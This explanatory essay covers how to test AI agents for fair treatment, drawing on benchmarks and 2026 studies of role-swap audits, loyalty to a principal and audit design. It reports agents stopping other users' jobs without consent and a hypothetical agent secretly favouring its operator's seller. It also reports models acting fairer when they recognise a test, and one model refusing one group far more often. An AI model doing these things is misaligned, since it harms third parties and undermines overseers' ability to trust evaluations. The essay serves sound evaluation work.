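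Suppose an agent balances harms over time by sending the crew to whichever household lost out last time. Over ten storms, Greta and Omar get five visits each, but a tester who looks at only one night can mistake this for favouritism. If the agent has a record that Omar lost out last time, it will send the crew to him tonight wherever he lives, and the swap will show a gap of 100 points. The tester can avoid this by moving the history along with the house or by comparing whole series of decisions. People seem to give such claims more weight than models do. In the disputed kidney cases, people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited, while models gave more to the years the patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards.

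### Group membership

Race, sex and religion should sometimes change a decision, though name-swap audits assume they shouldn't. Suppose a clothing shop doesn't allow its staff to cover their heads, and one applicant comes to an interview in a baseball cap and another in a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the shop may ask the first applicant to take off the cap but can't treat the hijab the same way.

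Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a benchmark to test whether models recognise such cases. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. Their benchmark has eight scenarios with 2,000 questions each. Half of the questions in each scenario call for distinguishing between two groups, and half for treating them the same. The possible answers to each question are one group, the other group, or no difference.

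Four scenarios are descriptive, meaning their answers depend on facts, such as what the law permits or which groups could claim asylum. The other four are normative, so their answers depend on values. They concern which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, which of two offensive phrases is worse, whether to recruit more people from a group into an occupation, and who should avoid wearing something with cultural significance, such as a war bonnet.

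For the 1,000 questions that call for a difference, let *A* be the number of times the model picks the right group, *B* the number of times it picks the wrong one and *C* the number of times it sees no difference. For the other 1,000 questions, let *D* and *E* be the numbers of times it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two scores are

difference awareness = *A*/(*A* + *B* + *C*),

contextual awareness = *A*/(*A* + *D* + *E*).

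Here, *C* counts missed differences and *D* + *E* counts improper ones. Suppose a model gets *A* = 600, *B* = 100 and *C* = 300, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other questions. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, has a perfect difference awareness of 1 but a contextual awareness of only 0.5. Every name-swap audit would pass a model that never distinguishes between groups, even though its difference awareness is 0.

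Wang and colleagues tested ten models for difference awareness and contextual awareness in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect on older fairness benchmarks but seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after such an instruction, that neither sex was.

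Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for the normative questions are open to dispute, and they let users leave out scenarios whose values they don't share. They also note that American law has been moving towards ignoring group differences, citing *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against considering race in university admissions. Somebody who agrees with that ruling as a general principle would reject the benchmark's answer that a profession should make a special effort to recruit Black Americans where they are underrepresented. They would think it right to treat the groups the same, which the benchmark counts as missing a difference. The ruling doesn't affect the factual questions, and it has little bearing on whether one insult is worse than another.

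More recent evidence suggests that models fall back on equal treatment even when they can recognise a difference. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models on the four normative scenarios, asking each model to decide whether group membership should matter before it answered the question. This two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and scenario, even against a method that showed the model worked examples from the same scenario. In six of the seven models whose internal activity the researchers could examine, activity during ordinary answering leaned towards equal treatment in more than 70% of cases.

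The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because many models were poor at the first step. Half of the questions call for a difference, so a model with good judgement should say that group membership matters on about half of them. The table shows how often three of the models said so.

| Model | Harmful assumptions | Offensive phrases | Recruitment | Cultural items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
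| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26% | 99% | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 33% | 97% | 11% |

Llama 3 8B had replaced one shortcut, treating everyone the same, with another, treating people differently. The difference awareness score counts only questions where differentiating is correct, so a model can raise its score by differentiating on every question. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to the first step. That helped with recruitment and cultural items, but for harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, it worked hardly any better than giving them the wrong answer. Asking first whether a difference matters clearly weakens the habit of equal treatment, but there is much less evidence that it teaches a model when to make an exception.

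The scores can also depend heavily on the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested the small model Llama 3.2 3B on offensive phrases with 22 prompt combinations. The model's difference awareness ranged from 0.015 to 0.444, and its contextual awareness from 0.017 to 0.891. Each score was an average over repeated runs, so chance can't explain much of the spread.

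A tester can apply the same idea to the repair agent without settling any large question about group differences. Suppose the agent closes a repair request if the householder doesn't answer the phone. Some observant Jews don't use the phone on the Sabbath, so an unanswered call on a Saturday is much weaker evidence that such a household no longer needs help. If the file notes that the household keeps the Sabbath, the agent should leave the request open on Saturday, but the note should make no difference on a Tuesday.

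## May an AI agent favour the person it works for?

An AI agent may favour the person it works for if its job is to represent that person, as a negotiator does. It still may not lie to other people or wrong them, and it should favour the person it works for by the same amount, whoever that person is. The dispatcher in the storm example works for the utility, which serves Greta and Omar alike, so it has no reason to prefer either of them.

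Suppose instead that the utility has one crew for two cold houses on the same street and lets the neighbours, Greta and Omar, agree on who gets the crew tonight. An AI agent negotiates for Greta. She is the agent's *principal*, the person it acts for, and she would be annoyed to learn that it had given Omar's comfort the same weight as hers.

### Special obligations

Most people think they owe more to their children, friends and clients than to strangers. Philosophers call these duties special obligations and disagree about what justifies them.

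Bernard Williams, in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), considered a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A defender of impartial morality might justify saving her on the ground that everyone does better if husbands rescue their wives. Williams replied that a man who needs this justification has "one thought too many", because the fact that she is his wife should be enough. The argument is persuasive about marriage but doesn't apply well to software. It depends on attachments that give a person a reason to go on living, and an agent has no such attachment to Greta, whom it works for because she opened an account.

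Samuel Scheffler's proposal in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) fits better. He held that people may give their own concerns extra weight, up to a limit. In a simplified form, if the weight is *M*, a person may take a benefit *g* that costs somebody else *c* as long as

*M* × *g* ≥ *c*.

Suppose tonight's crew can spare either Greta 6 hours of cold or Omar 9. With *M* = 1, Greta has to let Omar have the crew. With *M* = 2, her 6 hours count as 12, so she may press for it, but she would have to give way if Omar faced 13. If Greta may press her claim in person, it is hard to see why she may not send an agent to do it. This is probably the best argument for a partial AI agent, because it doesn't require the agent to have attachments. It also limits the agent to claims Greta could press herself, because she can't give it a permission she doesn't have.

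In "Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?" (1984), Shelly Kagan pointed out a flaw in Scheffler's proposal. If the extra weight lets me keep a sum of money that would have saved a stranger, it also seems to let me kill a stranger to gain that sum. The proposal therefore needs a separate rule against doing harm. Under that rule, Greta's agent may decline to argue Omar's case but may not cancel his booking.

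Stricter impartialists reject the extra weight. William Godwin argued in 1793 that if a fire threatens a great writer and a chambermaid, we should save the writer even if the chambermaid is our own mother, and asked what magic there was in the word "my". Few people have gone that far. Robert Goodin's "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988) is more moderate, and treats special duties as a way of dividing up general ones. For example, patients do better when each has their own doctor than when each gets a small share of every doctor's time. On this view, loyalty is justified only if the arrangement works, and people with no assigned protector, such as Omar, who has no agent, remain everyone's responsibility.

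Scheffler later took seriously the complaint that special obligations further benefit people who already have good relationships. The complaint is stronger for AI agents because a good negotiating agent may cost money, whereas Omar can make friends without paying.

### Loyalty in agency law

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, goes further than Scheffler and makes loyalty a duty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that everything a human agent does within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit. An agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 can't keep the $1,000. The duty also covers what the instructions leave out, because no principal can list in advance everything the agent should avoid.

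Riedl and Desai worry most about divided loyalty in AI agents. A user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. It buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller, and the user never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. A role-swap test between buyer and seller might well miss this, since the agent could overcharge every buyer equally.

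A principal's authority never overrides the law, so Greta can't authorise her agent to defraud Omar. In American law, a human agent who defrauded him would be personally liable, even if following her orders. The law also encourages agents to disclose whom they act for, so that Omar can decide whether to deal with that person. Riedl and Desai warn against applying all of this to software, because the threat of damages deters people but not programs.

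Unlike Scheffler's weight, the law lets a lawyer negotiating a sale ignore how much the buyer will suffer from a high price. Within the limits of honesty and lawful conduct, *M* is in effect infinite. That seems tolerable when the other side has a lawyer too, but much less so when an agent that can write a thousand messages an hour is bargaining with a tired neighbour over a warm house.

One agent can act for both neighbours if both consent, but it must then deal fairly with each and can't favour either. So if Greta and Omar share a scheduling agent, the ordinary role-swap test applies again.

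### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the guidance now follows five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Another value, care, covers other people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms.

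According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model should be objective by default. It can take a side when asked, but it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Someone who asks a chatbot to negotiate for them has asked for an advocate. But if they ask who was right in a quarrel, they want a judgement, so the chatbot isn't being loyal if it habitually sides with whoever tells the story.

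Loyalty also means keeping secrets. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. She has mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation, and the message should leave it out. Hardly anyone would disagree, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. A harder case would be Omar asking Greta's agent directly whether she could stay with her sister tonight.

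The rule most relevant to Omar concerns side effects. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), explains that the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. Until October this rule was at the highest level of the Spec, where no instruction could override it. It is now a user-level rule, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice given what users could already do. The arrangement is still odd for Omar, because Greta can give the permission while he bears the effect. The Spec's rules on serious harm still protect him, but a night in a cold house may fall well short of serious harm.

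Anthropic's constitution sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It shouldn't deceive or harm third parties for a principal, and it should treat instructions from third parties as information, not as orders. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict how it helps their users but can't turn it against those users, which would rule out the secret deal at $450.

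Both companies therefore permit partiality within limits, but neither says how much. Their texts also describe intended behaviour, and Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Swapping the principal

An agent that may favour its principal will fail an ordinary role-swap test, and should. What has to stay the same is the treatment of whoever is the principal. To check this, a tester needs four versions of the case, with each neighbour in each house and each neighbour as the principal. The instructions to the agent stay word for word the same apart from the names. Suppose one house is somewhat colder than the other, and the negotiations end like this (the figures are invented):

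| Lives in the colder house | Agent works for | Colder house gets tonight's crew |
|---|---|---|
| Greta | Greta | 85% |
| Greta | Omar | 45% |
| Omar | Omar | 75% |
| Omar | Greta | 35% |

If a tester kept Greta as the principal and exchanged the houses, the figure would fall from 85% to 35%, a gap of 50 points. With Omar as the principal, the same exchange gives a gap of 30 points in the other direction. Neither gap measures bias, because each mixes the agent's loyalty to its principal with how it treats Greta and Omar as people.

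The remedy is to make "has the agent" part of the role, like the temperature. Write *g*(*x*, *y*) for the rate at which the colder house gets the crew when *x* lives there and *y* is the principal. Invariance then requires

*g*(Greta, Greta) = *g*(Omar, Omar) and *g*(Greta, Omar) = *g*(Omar, Greta).

The agent fails both conditions by 10 percentage points. When it works for the person in the colder house, that person gets the crew in 85% of runs if she is Greta and 75% if he is Omar. When it works for the other person, those rates fall to 45% and 35%. The effect of loyalty is much larger than this 10-point gap. Having the agent on their side raises the rate by 40 points for both Greta (85 − 45) and Omar (75 − 35).

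It would be natural to conclude that the agent is equally loyal to both and has a separate lean towards Greta. But the four runs can't establish that. Two quite different agents would produce exactly these figures:

| | Greta in colder house, agent neutral | Omar in colder house, agent neutral | Points added for Greta as principal | Points added for Omar as principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards Greta | 65% | 55% | 20 | 20 |
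| Works harder for Greta | 60% | 60% | 25 | 15 |

For example, when Omar is the principal and Greta has the colder house, the rate is 65 − 20 = 45% for one agent and 60 − 15 = 45% for the other. With two neighbours and one crew, the agent can only help one by taking from the other, so extra effort for Greta and a general preference for her look the same. Two further runs distinguish them by having the agent work for the utility and owe neither neighbour anything.

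Both agents treat Omar unfairly, but they need different fixes. A model that leans towards Greta would also favour her when acting as a dispatcher or a judge. Unequal effort would show only when the model represents somebody, so a developer who tested it as a neutral decision-maker would miss the problem.

As with other relevant differences, someone accountable for the agent has to decide before the test whether a 40-point preference for the person it works for is too much, and what the agent must not do to favour that person.

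### Do models already make exceptions for people close by?

Language models relax moral rules for family and friends. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against killing or breaking the law. In 178 of the dilemmas, they replaced a stranger with somebody close, for example by changing "hostages" to "your family". Each model answered every version 60 times, with varied wording and order.

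In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Closeness made nearly all of them more likely to break it. The study also tested vivid descriptions of suffering and explicit mentions of the benefits, and most of the shifts it measured were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than older ones, while newer versions of open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more.

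Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Closeness shifted people's answers by 12.2 points on average, more than either of the other changes, whereas most models responded most to the mention of benefits. It is unclear whether models make exceptions in the same dilemmas as people. For the models that Sauter and Schirmer single out as each provider's best match, the correlation with people's shifts under closeness ranged from 0.09 to 0.43. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

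This is evidence that models have learned ordinary ideas about special obligations. It is weak evidence about loyalty to a principal, because the models answered as if the family were their own. A model that bends a rule by 10 points for "your family" might bend it by 2 or by 20 for a paying user. The hostages became relatives while the kidnapper remained a stranger, and no one tested the swapped case, in which the kidnapper is the brother.

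### One agent each, or one for everybody

Goodin's defence of special duties depends on results, so it matters whether people do better when each has their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios where users wanted different things from one shared resource, but a sensible compromise was usually possible. The agents in the teams discussed below could message each other.

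| Shared resource | What counted as success | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: agent each | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
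| Clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the remaining setting, personal assistants arranged a joint meal or trip. One user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did.

Most of the failures had causes other than selfishness. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 agents never interfered in this way and still reached only 30% of the best possible value.

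In the clinic scenarios, agents often let down their own patients. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had mostly booked the patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. If anything, these agents were too considerate of third parties. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on what they heard from relatives and book before ending the call raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3%, apparently without those instructions.

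The assistants come closest to disloyalty in how they treat other people's users. In 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the special request. Many of these agents may not have known about the request. It had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent hadn't yet seen it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the block.

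The study is good evidence that giving everybody an agent doesn't automatically serve everybody, but weak evidence that partiality is the cause. The coordinator differed from the teams in whom it served and in what it knew, because it saw all the requests at once. Separating these two differences would take a team whose agents each work for one user but see every request. The experiment also doesn't show whether any user, under another name, would have got more from the same agent.

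### People the agent doesn't work for

Omar's protection depends partly on whether he can object afterwards. The law helps people who deal with an agent directly. Riedl and Desai mention an Air Canada chatbot that offered a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him the difference. The passenger knew which company he had dealt with and had kept a record of the conversation.

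Many people affected by an agent will have neither advantage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company running the agent may have a record of every step, while the passenger gets no notice, no reference number and nowhere to ask for a correction.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, for signs of such arrangements. Forty clearly showed which tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly showed some record of its actions. Only two clearly described how to repair a wrong action, and only one described how anybody could contest it. These counts measure what developers and researchers publish, so companies may have complaint procedures that the documents leave out. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, which makes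 it more striking that almost none described a way to object.

If Greta's agent persuades the utility's booking system to move Omar's appointment to the morning, he may learn only that no crew is coming. He can't tell whether he was moved because another house was colder, because a neighbour had an agent, or because that agent tried harder for Greta than it would have for him if it had been his.

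## Can the design of a swap test create or hide a difference?

The design of a swap test can produce a false gap or hide a real one. Results can change depending on whether the model judges people one at a time or together, whether it can declare a tie, and whose name comes first. A model can also pass by choosing at random or declining to decide, so a gap of zero is little evidence on its own that the model treats the parties equally.

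### One appeal at a time, or several together

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how much the format of an audit matters. Fourteen models judged invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 templates by hand, guided by about 1.3 million real GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns. Each template appeared with men's and women's names signalling each of four races, which made 600 appeals.

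The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked the appeals in small bundles by priority, and divided $10,000 among the people in each bundle. In the single ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants scored 0.06 higher, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below, though that gap could be due to chance, and Black claimants ranked about the same as white claimants.

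The direction therefore clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, and both of their effects are tiny. A drop of one more place for an Asian claimant in one of fifteen lists would account for the whole 0.067.

Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. An open bundle for race contained the same appeal under four names. In a disguised bundle, the claimants also had different problems, such as a lost job and a broken-down car. Each problem appeared equally often with each race across the set, so differences between the problems averaged out.

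| | Open bundles | Disguised bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |
| Bundles varying race that the median model split equally | 100% | 2% |
| Bundles varying gender that the median model split equally | 100% | 28% |

The larger gaps may be partly due to chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so chance differences between models can't cancel out. A model that gives everybody $2,500 can't produce a gap by chance, but the amounts in the disguised bundles varied a great deal, so some gap would probably appear there even if the models ignored the names. Comparing claimants of the same race would have shown how large that gap is, but Lukk doesn't report such a comparison.

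Another flaw in the ranking task was that it allowed no ties. Models gave tied ranks anyway in 6.8% of the open bundles for race and 13.6% of those for gender, and Lukk's main analysis excluded these answers as invalid. Discarding ties is a risk because they are the clearest cases of equal treatment, though restoring them here changed the race results by at most 0.002 places.

Forcing a model to choose between two groups matters much more when the text doesn't settle the answer. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) asked models either yes-or-no questions about one group or questions that made them choose between two. In scenarios where somebody would gain an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women almost identically when asked about them separately, but picked the woman nearly nine times out of ten when it had to choose. The format made no significant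 difference when the text contained enough information to settle the answer.

### Hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, using 12 résumés, 12 credit applications and 12 emergency cases with the same 40 names that Lukk used. The models rated single files, answered yes or no, or ranked four files with ties allowed.

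The plan was to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian people with white people, and women with men. Each of these four comparisons was repeated in three fields and three formats, for 36 in total. With that many, about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the 36 was statistically significant.

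In single ratings for hiring, Black applicants still scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, about half of Lukk's figure. When two of the models repeated these ratings with reasoning on, the advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009. The results did not change when the models submitted decisions through a software function instead of as text.

The evidence against a ranking penalty is limited. The planned hiring rankings were too few to exclude a penalty as large as Lukk's 0.067 places, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more bundles. The combined data exclude a gap of more than 0.052 places between Black and white applicants. But Lukk found the penalty for Asian claimants, not Black ones, and Vohra and Ravikiran's study gives no such bound for Asian applicants. In lending and triage, the rankings couldn't reliably detect gaps smaller than 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively.

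Vohra and Ravikiran also gave their five models Lukk's original appeals. Both effects were in the same direction as before, though either could be due to chance. Something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal, or part of it may come from forbidding ties, as they concede.

### Planted gaps and a false reversal

A study that finds no gap is informative only if it would have detected a real one. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of known size to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis.

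| Planted gap | Recovered gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger gaps but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's effects are about the size of the smaller gaps, so this check doesn't show that the study would have detected them.

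The same study nearly produced a gap that didn't exist. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and reran a subset of the hiring ratings to see whether wording mattered. Under one new wording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points below white applicants, the reverse of the original result.

The error came from how they had matched names to applications. For example, suppose 40 names in the repeating order white, Black, Hispanic, Asian are assigned in rotation to 12 applications. Because 12 and 40 are both multiples of four, the first application gets only white names and the second only Black names. If the second application is weaker, Black applicants seem to do worse even when the model ignores names.

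In the actual subset, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 under the original wording, and those with white names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the races on the same applications, rewording changed the racial gap by only about 0.01 points. A new subset in which every application had the same mix of names confirmed this.

Running every case in both versions protects a role-swap test from this error. The test loses this protection if the tester drops failed runs or analyses only some cases, because the remaining runs with Omar in the cold house may then come from easier or harder emergencies than those with Greta there.

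### Who comes first in the list

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate in a list gained 0.11 places. This position effect was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049. The data are too imprecise to establish which effect is larger, but a tester can't ignore the order. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that the preference for early options grows with the length of the list. This preference persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering, so models respond more to an option's place in the list than to its number.

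In a role-swap test, the order of the calls can create a gap even if the agent ignores names. Suppose that in 20% of runs the repair agent simply sends the crew to the first call in the file. In the other 80%, it sends the crew to the cold house four times out of five, whoever lives there. If Greta's call always comes first, the cold house gets the crew in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84% of runs when she lives there, but in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% when Omar does, a gap of 20 points.

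Running both orders equally often and averaging the results removes this false gap, but it also shrinks any real one. Let *q* be the share of runs in which the order alone decides. Over both orders, those runs favour each house half the time, whoever lives there, so they contribute nothing to the gap. If the gap in the remaining runs is *D*, the tester observes only

(1 − *q*) × *D*.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined models' choices between pairs of texts and found that the order of the texts decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%. At 40%, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12. Reporting this share, *q*, along with the gap lets readers judge how much of the difference the order may be hiding.

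### Passing a visible test

Lukk suggests that models may split the money equally in open bundles because they detect an audit, or because the bundles resemble bias tests from their training. Lukk also mentions a more charitable explanation, that equal shares are right when the appeals differ only in a name.

Vohra and Ravikiran added a control: bundles of identical applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these and every open bundle for race, but never a disguised bundle. The ties therefore don't come from special caution about race.

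They could still come from the models recognising a test. When asked to say in their own words what the request was for, the models described 89% of the open race bundles and 89% of the hobby bundles as fairness or bias tests. Identical applications and an apparent test always occurred together, so the study can't separate their effects. The charitable explanation seems enough to me, since the instructions allowed ties and the applications were the same.

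Measuring whether a model recognizes a test is also difficult. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five answers, the models chose it for every open race bundle and 70% of the disguised ones, but also for 74% of placebo bundles, which contained no racial contrast. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised bundles as fairness tests, so the multiple-choice question had evidently suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that measures recognition well in one frontier model can do little better than chance in another.

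The agent is less likely to recognize the storm case as a test than it is an open bundle. Greta and Omar have different emergencies, and the agent never sees the original and swapped versions together, so it can't detect the swap from a single run. But a file that explicitly states each householder's race would still look like a bias test.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested whether stating identity openly changes models' decisions. They gave fourteen models 100 everyday dilemmas with two options each, and human raters marked which option was better for the person described. Each model decided first without identity information, then again for each of four people, whose gender and race the prompt either stated or hid in a logic puzzle with clues such as "Exactly 2 people are Asian."

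When the first decision had benefited the person, the models changed to a decision against them in roughly 10% of cases if the prompt stated the person's identity, and in nearly 15% if the model had to work it out from a hard puzzle. Changes against the person thus rose by 4.4 percentage points, while changes in their favour rose by only 0.9. These averages exclude one model that seldom gave a usable answer. The shift remained when the analysis included only people whom the model had identified correctly.

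Models differed widely. With the puzzle, Qwen3 VL 8B's score for its treatment of people (decisions in their favour minus decisions against them) was 10.6 points lower, while GPT-4o's was 4 points higher.

Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance", meaning that a model behaves fairly when a case looks like a fairness test. One of their controls casts doubt on that explanation. For six models, they changed the puzzle to one about favourite numbers and letters and signalled identity through names. In three small models, this reproduced at least 85% of the shift, so solving a puzzle was probably the main cause. In DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, it reproduced a third or less, which Shafiei and colleagues take as evidence that hiding the label matters. But this control also hid the label, so unless a name works like a label, their explanation predicts that these two models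 would shift about as much as they did with the original puzzle.

A role-swap tester also needs to know whether some groups lost more than others. All five racial and religious groups, including white people, did worse with the puzzle. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups grew only from 4.0 to 5.4 points, so a swap would cancel most of the 4.4-point rise.

Even so, the study is a good reason not to rely on labels. If a model passes on files that describe someone as "a Hispanic woman", that is much weaker evidence about files where it has to infer the same facts from a surname and an address than about files that state identity.

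Mentioning fairness in the instructions can also hide a bias. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. Asking for fair ratings removed this bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. A swap test should therefore ask for fairness only if the real instructions do.

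### Passing without being fair

An agent can pass a swap test even if it always burdens the same role for a bad reason. Lukk's models gave $691 less to people whose need had a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking, than to people who had made a more ordinary mistake, such as quitting to look for something better. When people with a stigmatised cause had taken a corrective step, such as starting treatment, the models gave them $795 more, or about $590 more without one outlier, Grok 4.20. A name swap can't detect these reasons, and whether they are bad is as disputed as it was for the kidney patients.

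To expose such a reason, a tester has to keep the names fixed and change one suspect fact at a time. For the repair agent, the tester could change only whether the household rents or owns its home. If the decision changes and that fact isn't on the utility's list of relevant facts, the agent has a problem that no name swap would reveal.

An agent that always tosses a coin also passes the swap test. Testers can detect it by changing a relevant fact. If the temperature in the newborn's house drops from 15°C to 5°C, the agent will still send the crew there only half the time.

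Choosing at random may be fair when the claims are equal, but the tester should check that the choice is random. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that models' choices were far from even, both when the models described their choices as random and when they were instructed to choose at random. Adding a neutral option reduced the number of definite choices, but the rest were still heavily skewed. A tester should therefore run a tie many times and report how often the agent makes a definite choice and whom it favours when it does.

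Refusing is a third way to pass, especially if the tester discards refusals. Suppose the repair agent declines to decide in 10% of runs when Greta has the cold house and in 40% when Omar does. When it decides, it sends the crew to the cold house 90% of the time in both versions. If the tester discards the refusals, the gap between the versions is zero. Over all runs, the crew reaches the cold house 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time when it is Greta's and 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time when it is Omar's, a gap of 27 points.

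Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found a real case of this. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting out a room or allocating housing assistance. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer. On questions about how it would feel, it refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 times for Americans. On questions about what to do, the figures were 58 and 33.

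Many audits delete refusals before measuring bias, which would remove this difference. Putting the refusals back didn't help, because the measures that could distinguish between responses mostly scored a polite refusal as unbiased. As a result, the North Koreans appeared to be treated better than when the refusals were deleted. One measure did detect the difference, but only because its list of hateful words included "can", which matched part of "I can't".

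Errors in counting refusals can also hide much of a difference. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed twenty refusals concerning North Koreans that used a curly one. This error would have cut the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the usual bias score. *Silenced Biases* (2025) likewise warns that refusals can make a model look fair while it keeps its biased associations.

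A test that records only who gets the crew can also miss differences in what the agent says. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that forced-choice tests can't detect these. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well, improved responses overall but widened the gaps in response quality between demographic groups. An agent might tell Greta when to expect a crew and where to find a heated shelter, but tell Omar only that he has to wait. To catch this, a tester has to compare the messages too.

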